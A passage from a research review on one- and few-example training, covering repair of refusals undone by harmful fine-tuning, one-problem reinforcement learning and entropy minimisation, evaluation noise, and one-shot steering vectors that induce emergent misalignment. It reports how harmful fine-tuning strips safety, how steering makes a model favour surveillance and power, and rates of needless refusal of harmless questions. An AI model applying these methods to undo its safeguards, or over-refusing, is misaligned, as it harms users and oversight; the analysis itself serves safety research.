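Chance in training is harder to rule out, because the paper doesn't repeat any of these runs with another seed. The seed controls little in the repair itself if the repair trains all the weights. But the damaged model was trained on 100 examples, whose order normally depends on the seed, and the table gives only one damaged baseline for all fourteen repairs. The refusals might have ranked differently on a second damaged model. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), three seeds of the same harmless fine-tune differed in harmful response rate by a median of 5 points and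 by up to 26.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that general refusals work better than specific ones. Their results are consistent with this, but the category labels are loose. The best-performing refusal is labeled "general" but concerns computer security, as does the malware refusal that performed worst. The listed general answers also differ in wording, and two are among the shortest. With only one refusal per category, we can't tell whether malware is a poor topic or this particular refusal was poor. Testing five refusals from each category would distinguish between these explanations.

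The category rows probably represent the typical case better, since the pool came from those eleven categories. If so, fine-tuning on a typical refusal repairs most of the damage, but the model still answers a few per cent of harmful requests.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their selection on three public safety datasets, with 10,000 examples from each, and on refusals written by four other models. The seven selected examples performed similarly on each model, leaving rates of 0.0% to 0.6% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 9.8% to 11.7% on Qwen, and 14.1% to 19.6% on Mistral. The researchers infer that the meaning of a refusal matters and its wording does not. However, the experiment compared only examples that had already been selected. It shows that several pools contain a good example, but it doesn't measure how the rejected examples perform, so it doesn't rule out an example effect.

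One of the seven, the winner from Anthropic's dataset, isn't a refusal in the usual sense. The user says "Tell me something bad" and the assistant replies that it doesn't understand the question. This example still brought both Llama models to 0.0%, which casts some doubt on the claim that the meaning of the refusal is what matters. The listing also appears to contain copying errors. The answers credited to Mistral and Qwen repeat answers from two of the public datasets word for word, so it is unclear which texts produced those two rows.

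### The gradient explanation

A refusal about security checks changed how the models answered requests on many other topics. Zhang and colleagues explain this with the gradient, the matrix of small weight changes that training on an example calls for. The gradient $G$ of any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces:

$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the size of piece $i$. After one step with learning rate $\eta$, the layer's output for an input $x$ changes by $-\eta \sum_i \sigma_i u_i (v_i^{\top} x)$. So piece $i$ changes the output along $u_i$, and only for inputs that have a component along $v_i$.

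The gradient for a refusal is approximately low-rank, meaning that a few rank-one pieces make up most of it. The 20 largest account for 86% of its squared size in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 95% in Qwen. This isn't specific to safety, because each token contributes one rank-one piece to a layer's gradient, so any short text gives a low-rank gradient. The paper gives no comparable percentages for other kinds of text.

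Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, compared 100 refusals with 100 answers to science questions using Fisher information, a quantity built from the gradients of many examples. The largest direction held 49% of the total for refusals and 27% for science answers. They estimated that refusals involved 8 important directions and science answers 11, a modest difference.

The more important claim is that different refusals share the same directions. To test it, Zhang and colleagues compared the gradient of one refusal with the average gradient over the whole pool. If the columns of $U$ and $\bar{U}$ are the $u_i$ directions of the two gradients, the overlap is

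$$\phi = \frac{\|U^{\top} \bar{U}\|_F^2}{\min\left(\text{rank}(U), \text{rank}(\bar{U})\right)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $U^{\top}\bar{U}$. The overlap is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. It ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across four models and three refusals. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was 0.85 for General-1, 0.84 for General-2 and 0.75 for General-3.

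As they stand, these figures are hard to reconcile with the spread in results among the fourteen refusals. If every refusal pushed the weights the same way, the malware refusal should have worked about as well as the others. But the paper gives overlaps only for the three general refusals, all of which succeeded. The eleven category refusals may overlap less, though probably they would have to overlap much less to explain the spread, since General-3 had an overlap of 0.75 and still left only 0.3% of harmful requests answered. Computing the gradients for the eleven category refusals would settle this and take little compute.

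It is also possible that all fourteen overlap strongly but differ in ways the measure does not capture. It uses only the $u_i$, so it ignores which inputs trigger the change. A ransomware refusal could push the model towards refusing in the same way as a general refusal, but on a narrower range of questions. Counting the remaining harmful answers by topic would help to test this, but the paper reports only totals. The measure also ignores signs, so $G$ and $-G$ have an overlap of 1 even though they have opposite effects on the refusal.

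The size of the update is also missing, and it clearly matters. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues added the main refusal directions directly to the weights, without training, and varied the strength $\alpha$. The harmful response rate stayed fairly high at small $\alpha$ and fell sharply to near zero above 0.8. Above 1.2, the model began refusing harmless requests. Some of the weaker refusals may therefore simply have needed more than ten updates.

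It is also unclear how much overlap to expect by chance. Two random sets of directions in a space of $d$ dimensions overlap on average by the larger set's size divided by $d$. With $d = 4{,}096$, that is 0.005 if the larger set has 20 directions and 0.73 if it has 3,000. An average over 256 refusals can have many directions, and the paper doesn't report how many the calculation kept.

The paper also proves that if the loss surface has a low effective rank $r$ and meets a standard condition on its slope, the number of updates needed grows with $r$ rather than with the number of weights. In line with this, Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered within ten epochs. The theorem concerns only the loss on the training example, so it explains why a model learns one refusal quickly but not why it then refuses other requests.

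Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 100 harmless examples and found that signs of refusal still built up inside the model when it read a harmful request, but a stronger signal to comply overtook them. Copying the safe model's final-layer activations into the damaged model restored 97% of the safe model's preference for refusing. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" cut the harmful response rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of the model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. If the damaged model can still recognise harmful requests, a repair only has to reconnect that recognition to a refusal, and one example might be enough.

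### A rerun with mixed results

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compared the one-refusal repair with their own method. They used the same question about security checks, with one of the three published answers. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also appears in the original paper, and the newer Qwen3.5-9B. The table converts their safety rates into harmful response rates, in per cent.

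| Training that damaged the model | Llama, damaged | Llama, repaired | Qwen, damaged | Qwen, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 82 | 0 | 97 | 64 |
| 500 harmful examples | 90 | 33 | 95 | 47 |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 89 | 87 | 98 | 98 |
| 500 harmful, plus dialogue summaries | 89 | 53 | 98 | 76 |
| 500 harmful, plus database queries | 80 | 65 | 96 | 93 |
| 500 harmful, plus mathematics | 88 | 67 | 99 | 60 |

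Only the first Llama result matches the original. Zhang and colleagues reported that Llama 3.1 returned to 0.3% or less after 500 or 1,000 harmful examples, with or without task data mixed in.

A single refusal may repair less the further the earlier training has gone. Mixing in task data lengthens the training, and the repair was weaker in all six cases with task data than after the same 500 harmful examples alone. When Li and colleagues lengthened the training on 100 harmful examples from 5 epochs to 30, the share of safe answers from repaired Qwen fell from 36% to 23%. But the three harmful datasets differ in content as well as size, so the content of the 1,000 examples may partly explain the 87%. Harmful response rates can't be used to judge how far the weights have moved, because they were already close to their maximum in both papers.

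The rerun also used different test questions and judge models, which could have affected the result. It gives one figure per setting, without repeated seeds. Li and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome because they have a competing method, which prepares a repair in advance from thousands of examples and left at most 6% of harmful requests answered. Even so, if one refusal were enough to restore safety after any amount of harmful training, the repair should have worked better despite these differences.

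The side effects also differed. In most settings the repair lowered task performance by no more than two points, as in the original. The exception was a Llama model trained only on harmless database queries, whose accuracy fell from 81% to 19%. The Llama model trained on the same queries plus harmful data fell only from 76% to 75%. The 19% could be the result of a single bad run, and repeating the repair with a few different seeds would show whether it is.

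### Other small safety sets

Most related work uses at least ten examples. Guo and colleagues reversed the damage from 100 harmless training examples with 10 safety examples, and the damage from 5,000 with 50. The harmful response rate was low again in both cases, and 0% with 10 safety examples. They ran every experiment with two seeds but report only averages. Like the rerun, their result suggests that longer training needs a larger repair.

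*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that 10 safety examples made reasoning models refuse nearly as well as 1,000 did, or even better. The paper calls this surface-level safety because the tuned models kept repeating stock phrases from their training examples. The one-refusal repair has a similar effect. In Zhang and colleagues' sample answer, the repaired Llama 3.1 declines a request about explosives and adds "Please follow safety guidelines", which is almost identical to the closing words of the refusal it was trained on.

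Ten safety examples may be too few when they are mixed into the customer's training data instead of being used after it. In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), ten examples with the ordinary fine-tuning loss left a harmful score of 31.5, while the paper's own method reached 4.6 with ten. The ordinary loss needed at least 100 examples to reach a score comparable to that method's. The paper's method trains the model to match the safe model's full set of word probabilities, which carries more information per example than one written answer.

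*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki et al., 2025) comes closest to measuring the typical case. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA on 20,000 harmless examples, mixed with safety examples from a pool of 2,483. They drew ten random sets of safety examples at each set size. Without safety examples, about 58% of the model's responses to a set of adversarial prompts were harmful.

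| Safety examples | Random draw (%) | Refusals only, balanced across harm categories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 ± 2.5 | 46.9 ± 1.6 |
| 100 | 38.7 ± 3.3 | 31.4 ± 4.1 |
| 150 | 27.4 ± 3.7 | 20.4 ± 3.0 |
| 250 | 14.4 ± 2.1 | 11.9 ± 1.5 |
| 500 | 8.7 ± 0.9 | 7.8 ± 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 ± 0.9 | 6.3 ± 0.7 |

Pham and colleagues describe the ± figures as confidence intervals. If these are 95% intervals for the mean of ten trials, results from single draws of 150 examples had a standard deviation of about 5 points, and those from single draws of 1,000 about 1.2 points. The draws may also have differed in their training seeds, in which case the spread includes the seed effect. Even so, the choice of examples still mattered at 150. Choosing well improved results by 7 points at 100 and 150 examples, and by less than 1 point at 500 and 1,000.

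Part of that gain comes from the mix of examples in the pool, which contains refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, ordinary helpful answers and needless refusals. In a separate comparison of 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm most.

Selecting examples can also help with much larger sets. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained reasoning models on 700 selected examples and matched the safety achieved by training on the full set of 40,000. Reaching the same level took 5,616 examples when another language model judged which to include, and 21,566 when simple rules were used.

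### Refusals of harmless questions

A model that refuses every request has a harmful response rate of zero. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) encountered this problem in control experiments that trained models on refusals, including one that used the same refusal text for every answer. Its safety measures could not be used to distinguish a model that could still answer selectively from one that had lost that ability, and the paper left the control unresolved.

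The models that Zhang and colleagues repaired had clearly not reached that state, because they still wrote database queries and solved mathematics problems. But the paper doesn't test the models on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" from XSTest, a common benchmark of this kind. A model could start refusing such questions without any drop in its mathematics score. The selection objective does little to prevent this, because its second term covers only the customer's task.

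Other safety tuning has greatly increased refusals of harmless questions. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The original refused 1.6% of harmless XSTest questions, and the tuned versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%. Pham and colleagues found that needless refusals became more common as they added safety examples, which suggests that very small sets would cause fewer. But their smallest set mixed 50 safety examples with 20,000 harmless ones, so the trend may not hold for the one-shot repair, which trains only on a single refusal.

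The wording of the refusals also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 256 safety examples, written either as bare statements of refusal or as explanations of why the request is a problem. On one set of harmful requests, the model trained on bare statements complied 3% of the time and the one trained on explanations 2%. On harmless XSTest questions, they complied 48% and 71% of the time, respectively. So even when two refusals both bring the harmful response rate to 0.0%, as General-1 and General-2 did, the repaired models could differ widely in how many harmless questions they refuse.

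## Reinforcement learning and entropy minimisation on one example

The studies in this section trained models in mathematical reasoning, not alignment. They are relevant because they trained on one example at a time, and one of them reported a separate result for each of 14 examples. The models are small, mostly from 2024, and far behind current ones, so the variation in their scores matters more here than the scores themselves.

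### Learning from a checkable reward

In these studies, a training example is a problem with its final answer but no worked solution. The model writes several solutions of its own, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the better solutions more likely. In GRPO, the algorithm used in most of these studies, the weight of solution $i$ in a group of $G$ depends on its advantage:

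$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If one of eight solutions is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong solution's is −0.38. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward.

In reinforcement learning, the seed determines which solutions the model samples and learns from. Two runs on the same problem with different seeds therefore train on different text, whereas fine-tuning on a written refusal uses the same text in every run.

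Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model already trained heavily on mathematics. They copied one problem 128 times to fill a batch and sampled eight solutions to each copy at every step, for up to 2,000 steps. They also added a small bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words. With the best single problem, the average score on six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on all 1,209 candidate problems gave 35.9%.

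To rank the candidates, Wang and colleagues first trained the model on the whole pool for 500 steps and recorded its accuracy on each problem in each pass through the data. If $s_{i,1}, \dots, s_{i,E}$ are the accuracies on problem $i$ over $E$ passes, its historical-variance score is

$$v_i = \text{var}(s_{i,1}, \dots, s_{i,E})$$

A high score means the model's accuracy on the problem changed a lot during training. Computing the score takes a full training run on the pool, so the method saves no computation, and Wang and colleagues do not claim it does.

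The top-ranked problem asks for the speed of the wind on a sail, given a formula for the pressure. The last step is to calculate the cube root of 2,048, which is 12.699, but the answer key has 12.8. In 128 attempts before any training, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 57.8% of the time and 12.8 only 6.3% of the time. It could already do nearly everything the problem required, but the program marked its most accurate answers wrong. With 6.3% of attempts rewarded, about 40% of the groups of eight would contain at least one rewarded solution, which is enough for training to start.

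### Results for 14 problems

Wang and colleagues trained a separate model on each of 14 problems and tested each model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table orders the problems by result.

| Variance rank | Subject | Step with best score | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 36.0 |
| 13 | Geometry | 1,940 | 74.4 |
| 1 (wind on a sail) | Algebra | 1,860 | 74.0 |
| 1,209 | Precalculus | 1,140 | 72.2 |
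| 605 | Precalculus | 1,040 | 71.8 |
| 1,201 | Geometry | 940 | 71.4 |
| 2 | Number theory | 220 | 70.6 |
| 17 | Counting and probability | 220 | 67.2 |
| 16 | Algebra | 600 | 67.0 |
| 4 | Number theory | 80 | 65.6 |
| 606 | Number theory | 460 | 64.4 |
| 7 | Intermediate algebra | 580 | 64.0 |
| 11 | Number theory | 20 | 64.0 |
| 1,207 | Geometry | 100 | 54.0 |
| 1,208 | Counting and probability | 240 | 45.0 |
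| All 1,209 problems | | 1,160 | 75.2 |

Twelve of the 14 problems raised the score by at least 28 points. The mean score for those twelve was 68.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Including the other two raises the standard deviation to 8.1 points.

The two weak problems had almost never earned a reward. The answer key for problem 1,207 is wrong (4/5 instead of 2/3), and problem 1,208 was too hard for the model. When every solution was marked wrong, the advantages were zero. Training on these problems still raised the score by 18 and 9 points, respectively, probably because of the entropy bonus. Wang and colleagues found that 20 steps of training with only that bonus raised the MATH500 score to 63.4%.

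The ranking helped avoid such failures but was otherwise of little use. The eight high-ranked problems averaged 68.4%, while the four successful ones from the middle and bottom of the ranking averaged 70.0%. A problem that the model never solves has no variance, so it ranks at the bottom, along with some problems that work well for training. The problem's subject was no more useful for choosing an example. Training on number-theory problem 11 gave a lower score on number theory (66.1%) than training on precalculus problem 605 did (82.3%).

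Wang and colleagues say that one-example training works for nearly all problems in the pool. These 14 problems can't settle that claim, because eight came from the top 17 ranks and none was chosen at random. How often training on a randomly chosen problem would fail depends on how many of the 1,209 problems are mislabelled or too hard, which the paper does not report.

The table also gives each model's best score from any version, with versions saved every 20 steps. Picking the best of up to 100 versions on the test itself inflates every score, probably most for long runs, which have more versions. Even without this inflation, a gap of two or three points on 500 questions could easily be chance.

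The table has only one run per problem, so it doesn't separate the effect of the example from the effect of the seed. The sail problem scores 74.0% in the table and 74.8% elsewhere in the paper, apparently with the same settings. Numerical precision was a less expected source of variation. The untrained model scored 36.0% as downloaded and 39.6% after the training software had saved it in a different number format.

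Wang and colleagues compared selected and random examples on the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on the 16 top-ranked problems gave an average of 42.5% over the six tests, and training on 16 random ones gave 40.2%. More than half of that gap comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, and the random set did better on two of the six tests. The advantage of selection is uncertain because the comparison used only one random draw and one run of each set.

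In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B separately on one problem from each of several branches of mathematics. Problems from prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra and number theory raised its mathematics score from 20.4% to between 36.3% and 38.0%, but the geometry problem lowered it to 15.5%. The problems had been chosen to have the same score on another measure of usefulness for training, so that measure did not predict this harm. Even the geometry problem raised the average over all subjects, from 6.4% to 23.8%. The untrained model had scored only 5.1% in biology, which is less than guessing should achieve on multiple-choice questions, so many of its answers were probably in a form the marking program couldn't read.

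### How much of the gain depends on the example

Most of the improvement in the 14-problem table may also come from answer format. The marking program looks for a final answer in a box, and the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B produced one for only 60% of MATH500 questions. Wang and colleagues therefore tried rewarding any readable boxed answer, right or wrong. Accuracy reached 65.4% when training on the sail problem and 65.0% when training on the whole pool, both about 29 points above the untrained model.

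Compared with the format-reward control, the choice of problem looks much more important. Models trained on the four weakest of the twelve successful problems scored between 64.0% and 65.6%, no better than the control, while the model trained on the best problem scored about nine points higher. Training on nearly every problem teaches the model to box its answer, and training on some problems improves its score further.

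Changes to the sail problem support the same conclusion. When Wang and colleagues reduced it to "calculate the cube root of 2,048", training on it gave a score of 65.4%, compared with 72.8% for the full problem under the same rule for choosing the saved version of the model. They suggest that the full problem gives the model more ways of reasoning to explore. Correcting the answer key to 12.7 made little difference (73.4%). Changing the answer to 4, which the model could learn to produce, lowered the score to 57.0%. Changing it to a large number that the model never guessed gave 64.4%, about the same as the entropy bonus alone.

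*Spurious Rewards*, a study of training with uninformative or misleading rewards, provides a broader comparison. One of its co-authors lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains on MATH500 in the Interconnects newsletter article *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

| What earned a reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 24.6 |
| The model's own most common answer | 23.2 |
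| Correct answers to one example | 21.4 |
| Only incorrect answers | 21.2 |
| Any boxed answer | 19.8 |
| Random choice | 15.8 |

Training on one example with correct rewards was only 0.2 points better than rewarding wrong answers, so it is hard to attribute much of the gain to the example. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In a toy problem with two equally good actions, GRPO drifted towards the one the starting model already favoured. If a model's favoured way of answering is usually good, almost any problem that causes this drift will help.

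The same kind of control would be useful for methods that restore safety by fine-tuning a model on one refusal. Fine-tuning on one harmless exchange instead would show how much of the recovery requires a refusal.

### Minimising entropy on one problem

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, dispensed with the reward. Their method has the model answer one problem and then trains it to be more certain of each word it wrote. Let $q_{t,v}$ be the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at position $t$, given the problem and the answer so far. The entropy at that position is

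$$H_t = -\sum_{v} q_{t,v} \log q_{t,v}$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and largest when all tokens are equally likely. The loss is the average of $H_t$ over the answer. Wang and colleagues had rewarded higher entropy and Gao and colleagues pushed it down, yet both reported large gains.

Gao and colleagues chose the problem by sampling several answers to each candidate and looking for the greatest variance in correctness. If the model is right with probability $p$, this variance is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when the model is right half the time. This selection requires an answer key, although the training does not. Their example is the same sail problem, with the same key of 12.8, but the correct answer is 12.7. In the sample that Wang and colleagues took from the 1.5-billion-weight model, the variance would be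 0.06 with the key of 12.8 and 0.24 with 12.7. The problem therefore looks like a good choice only when graded against the correct answer, though the larger model that Gao and colleagues used may behave differently.

Ten training steps raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics, logic and coding tests from 29.2% to 51.1%. Gao and colleagues trained 13,440 models but do not report results for different single problems, so the paper gives no estimate of how much the choice of example matters.

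It does report a very large seed effect. Across 16 seeds with identical settings, the average score on four mathematics tests differed by up to a factor of two. This is probably because training is so short. At a batch size of 64, ten steps cover about 640 sampled answers, whereas Wang and colleagues sampled 1,024 at every step. Performance also peaks around step 10 and then declines, so a run that progresses slightly faster or slower will have passed its peak or not yet reached it by then.

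The headline results are peak scores. Gao and colleagues chose a sampling temperature of 0.5 partly because results vary more at that setting, which makes a high peak more likely. If results are normally distributed, the best of 16 runs will average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. The reported scores on the four mathematics tests average 56.0%, against 31.3% for the untrained model. If 56.0% was the best of a group of runs and twice the worst, the worst run scored 28.0%, slightly below the untrained model. A single run should be expected to produce a smaller gain than the published one.

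The gains also depended on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B improved by only 1.1 points on the six tests, and a model that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning lost 4.8 points.

### Models that are already good at the task

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, propose that one-example training works only where the model is already strong. They measure strength by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled solutions is correct. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the estimate for one problem is

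$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps on one random problem, on a second random choice (apparently a pair of problems), on one problem selected by historical variance, and on the full training set. They trained on mathematics problems for the mathematics test and on logic puzzles for the other tests. The scores are percentages.

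| Model and test | Already strong? | Untrained | One random | Second random choice | One selected | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | Yes | 40.8 | 58.7 | 63.0 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, newly defined operations | Yes | 27.2 | 60.4 | 67.2 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, counterfactual questions | Yes | 17.2 | 36.8 | 56.8 | 38.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen, SynLogic puzzles | No | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
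| Llama, MATH500 | No | 32.5 | 30.5 | 33.1 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama, newly defined operations | Yes | 60.4 | 73.6 | 70.0 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama, SynLogic puzzles | No | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

The pattern fits the hypothesis well. On SynLogic, a synthetic logic puzzle dataset, training on the full set improved both models greatly, but training on one or two puzzles barely improved them. The selected puzzle was a poor test because Qwen never solved it and so never earned a reward. Wu and colleagues therefore tried two puzzles that the models sometimes solved. Both models quickly learned these and improved on puzzles of the same type, but not on other types.

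The starting score alone doesn't separate strong cases from weak ones. Qwen began at 45.2% on BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks, compared with 40.8% on MATH500. Wu and colleagues still class BBH as weak, based on their pass@k measurements, and one-example training lowered the BBH score to about 40%.

The hypothesis partly explains why the choice of example can seem unimportant. If training mainly brings out an ability the model already has, many problems will work, and no single problem will teach the ability to a model that lacks it.

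However, the results for strong cases vary more than this account suggests. Wu and colleagues conclude that selection has limited impact, but on MATH500, training on the selected problem gave a score 6.5 points higher than training on the random one. The random problem gave 58.7%, barely better than the 57.5% from random rewards on the full training set. On the counterfactual questions, the second random choice, which used two problems, gave a score about 20 points higher than either single problem. That gap is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions, but it could come from using two problems or from the training seed, since each choice was run only once. A model that is already strong can gain from one example, but how much it gains may still depend on the example.

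The gains may also come from contamination, meaning that the model saw the test questions before the experiment. Wu and colleagues gave each model the first 60% of a question and asked it to continue. Qwen reproduced the rest exactly for 21.2% of MATH500 questions and 33.7% of questions from AMC 2023, a 40-question competition test. Llama did so for 3.8% of MATH500 questions and none from AMC 2023. Neither model could complete any of the questions about newly defined operations, but one-example training worked on those too, so contamination is not necessary for the effect. It may still inflate Qwen's gains in mathematics. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists contamination as one of three reasons to doubt published gains. The others are that trained models often get a larger budget in testing than the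 models they are compared with, and that training can turn "I don't know" into a confident guess.

### Noise in small tests

Many of these papers rely on very small tests. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. This measures variation from sampling, not from retraining.

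They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The upper figure is probably a range, because a score based on 30 independent right-or-wrong answers should have a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points. In their main results table, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 are mostly between 3 and 7 points, with a maximum of 8.9. On MATH500, they are usually below 2. Running the same model on five computer clusters also changed AIME scores by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds.

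Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under uniform conditions. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. On retesting, the three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from. DeepScaleR still showed a gain, scoring 37.0%. The retest may be too harsh on some models, because one of its main comparisons sets each model's average against the spread of single test runs, and an average of ten runs is about three times as precise as one run. Judged by the precision of the average, STILL-3's 6-point gain on AIME 2024 is probably more than decoding randomness, although it gained less than 2 points on each of the other five tests.

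They recommend at least ten seeds for tests as small as AIME, with the mean and standard deviation reported, and they used three for larger tests. They also advise researchers to:

- tune the sampling settings for each model and then keep them fixed across tests
- allow answers long enough to finish
- use the prompt format the model expects
- extract answers with a program that recognises equivalent expressions
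- release the code, prompts and outputs in a standard software environment.

Wang and colleagues partly met this standard. They ran the smallest tests eight times and averaged the results, but ran the others once, at temperature zero.

The retest did not include their one-example models, but the untrained models they started from scored much higher in it than in their paper. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 25.0% over the six tests instead of 17.6%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 32.7% instead of 22.4%. If the scores after training stayed the same, the gain from one example would fall from 18.1 to 10.7 points for the smaller model and from 17.8 to 7.5 for the larger. These are rough estimates, because scores after training might also rise under the new conditions. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare results from several other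 reinforcement-learning papers with official or standardised results. They report that some trained models scored lower than their starting models did when tested properly.

A low baseline also makes the examples look more alike than they are. From a baseline of 36.0%, training on any one of the twelve successful problems in the table of 14 raised the MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points. From the retest's baseline of 51.7%, the gains were 12 to 23 points, so the best of the twelve raised the score almost twice as much as the worst. From that baseline, training on problem 1,207 added only two points, and training on problem 1,208 lowered the score.

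### The effect of the training seed

None of these one-example reinforcement-learning papers repeats training on the same problem with different seeds. The nearest evidence comes from studies that trained on ordinary datasets. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) used three training seeds for each of two methods and two model sizes, and found standard deviations of 0.40 to 0.60 points in the average over six mathematics tests. *QLPO* (2026), also with three seeds, found standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.7 points over five tests.

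Three runs alone give an imprecise estimate of spread. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs extends from about half to six times the estimate. But the eight estimates in the two 2026 studies agree well, and pooling them gives a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, with an interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.8 if the true spread is the same in every case.

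Wang and colleagues report averages over six tests for five of their 14 problems. These averages range from 33.5% to 35.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.0. All five problems gave good results, but the spread among them was still about twice what the training seed alone would produce, assuming the seed matters no more when training on one problem than on thousands. It may matter more, as it clearly does in entropy minimisation.

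When two methods perform similarly, which one scores higher can still depend on the seed. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared GRPO with a variant of it on AIME questions, using three training seeds. With one attempt per question, the variant was ahead by 1.0 point on one seed and behind by 0.1 and 0.5 points on the other two. With 256 attempts, it was ahead on all three.

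## Steering vectors made from one or a few examples

A researcher can make a steering vector by averaging or by training. Averaging takes the difference in activations between the two prompts in each contrasting pair, then computes the mean across pairs, as Panickssery and colleagues did with multiple-choice questions. Training starts from an arbitrary vector and adjusts it by gradient descent until it makes the model produce a chosen output. Averaged vectors are usually made from dozens or hundreds of pairs, while a trained vector can be made from a single example.

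### Training a vector on one example

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ the text that the researcher wants the model to produce. The model's weights stay fixed, and training looks for the vector $v$ that minimises

$$L(v) = -\sum_k \log P(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}; v)$$

Here $P(\dots; v)$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token of $y$ when the researcher adds $v$ to its activations at one layer. Each training step changes $v$ slightly to make $y$ more likely. The random seed matters if training starts from a random vector, because different starting points can lead to different solutions. The researcher must also choose a layer, a step size and a stopping point.

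Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, used this approach on the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct. The post describes four vectors, each trained on one example with a different harmful output as its target. Dunefsky trained them to give the target a set probability instead of the highest possible one, because this seemed to produce more general effects. He then asked the steered model eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues' study, sampled 150 to 200 answers to each at temperature 1, and had a Llama model score them. All four vectors made harmful answers much more common, even though the questions were unrelated to the training examples.

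The vectors did not all change the answers in the same way. Dunefsky counted telltale words in the first 100 answers to each question:

| Question and word | Vector 1 | Vector 2 | Vector 3 | Vector 4 | Unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling the world: "surveil" | 2 | 27 | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| Ruling the world: "suppress" | 3 | 18 | 19 | 10 | 0 |
| Making a wish: "power" | 11 | 5 | 4 | 18 | 0 |
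| Making money quickly: "crypto" | 20 | 18 | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Dinner party guests: "Hitler" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 0 |

Decoding randomness could easily explain the gap between 10 and 18 mentions of "surveil", but not the gap between 2 and 27, which is more than five standard errors. No vector was the strongest on every measure. Vector 1 produced the fewest mentions of surveillance but the most of cryptocurrency, and the model regularly invited Hitler to dinner only with vector 4.

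Steering strength may account for some of this. Dunefsky varied the strength of vector 4 and found that most answers stayed harmless at low strengths. At moderate strengths, harmful answers of a general kind became more common. At high strengths, the answers became less coherent and drifted back to the subject of the training example. Comparing vectors at one strength each therefore can't fully separate the effect of the example from the effect of strength.

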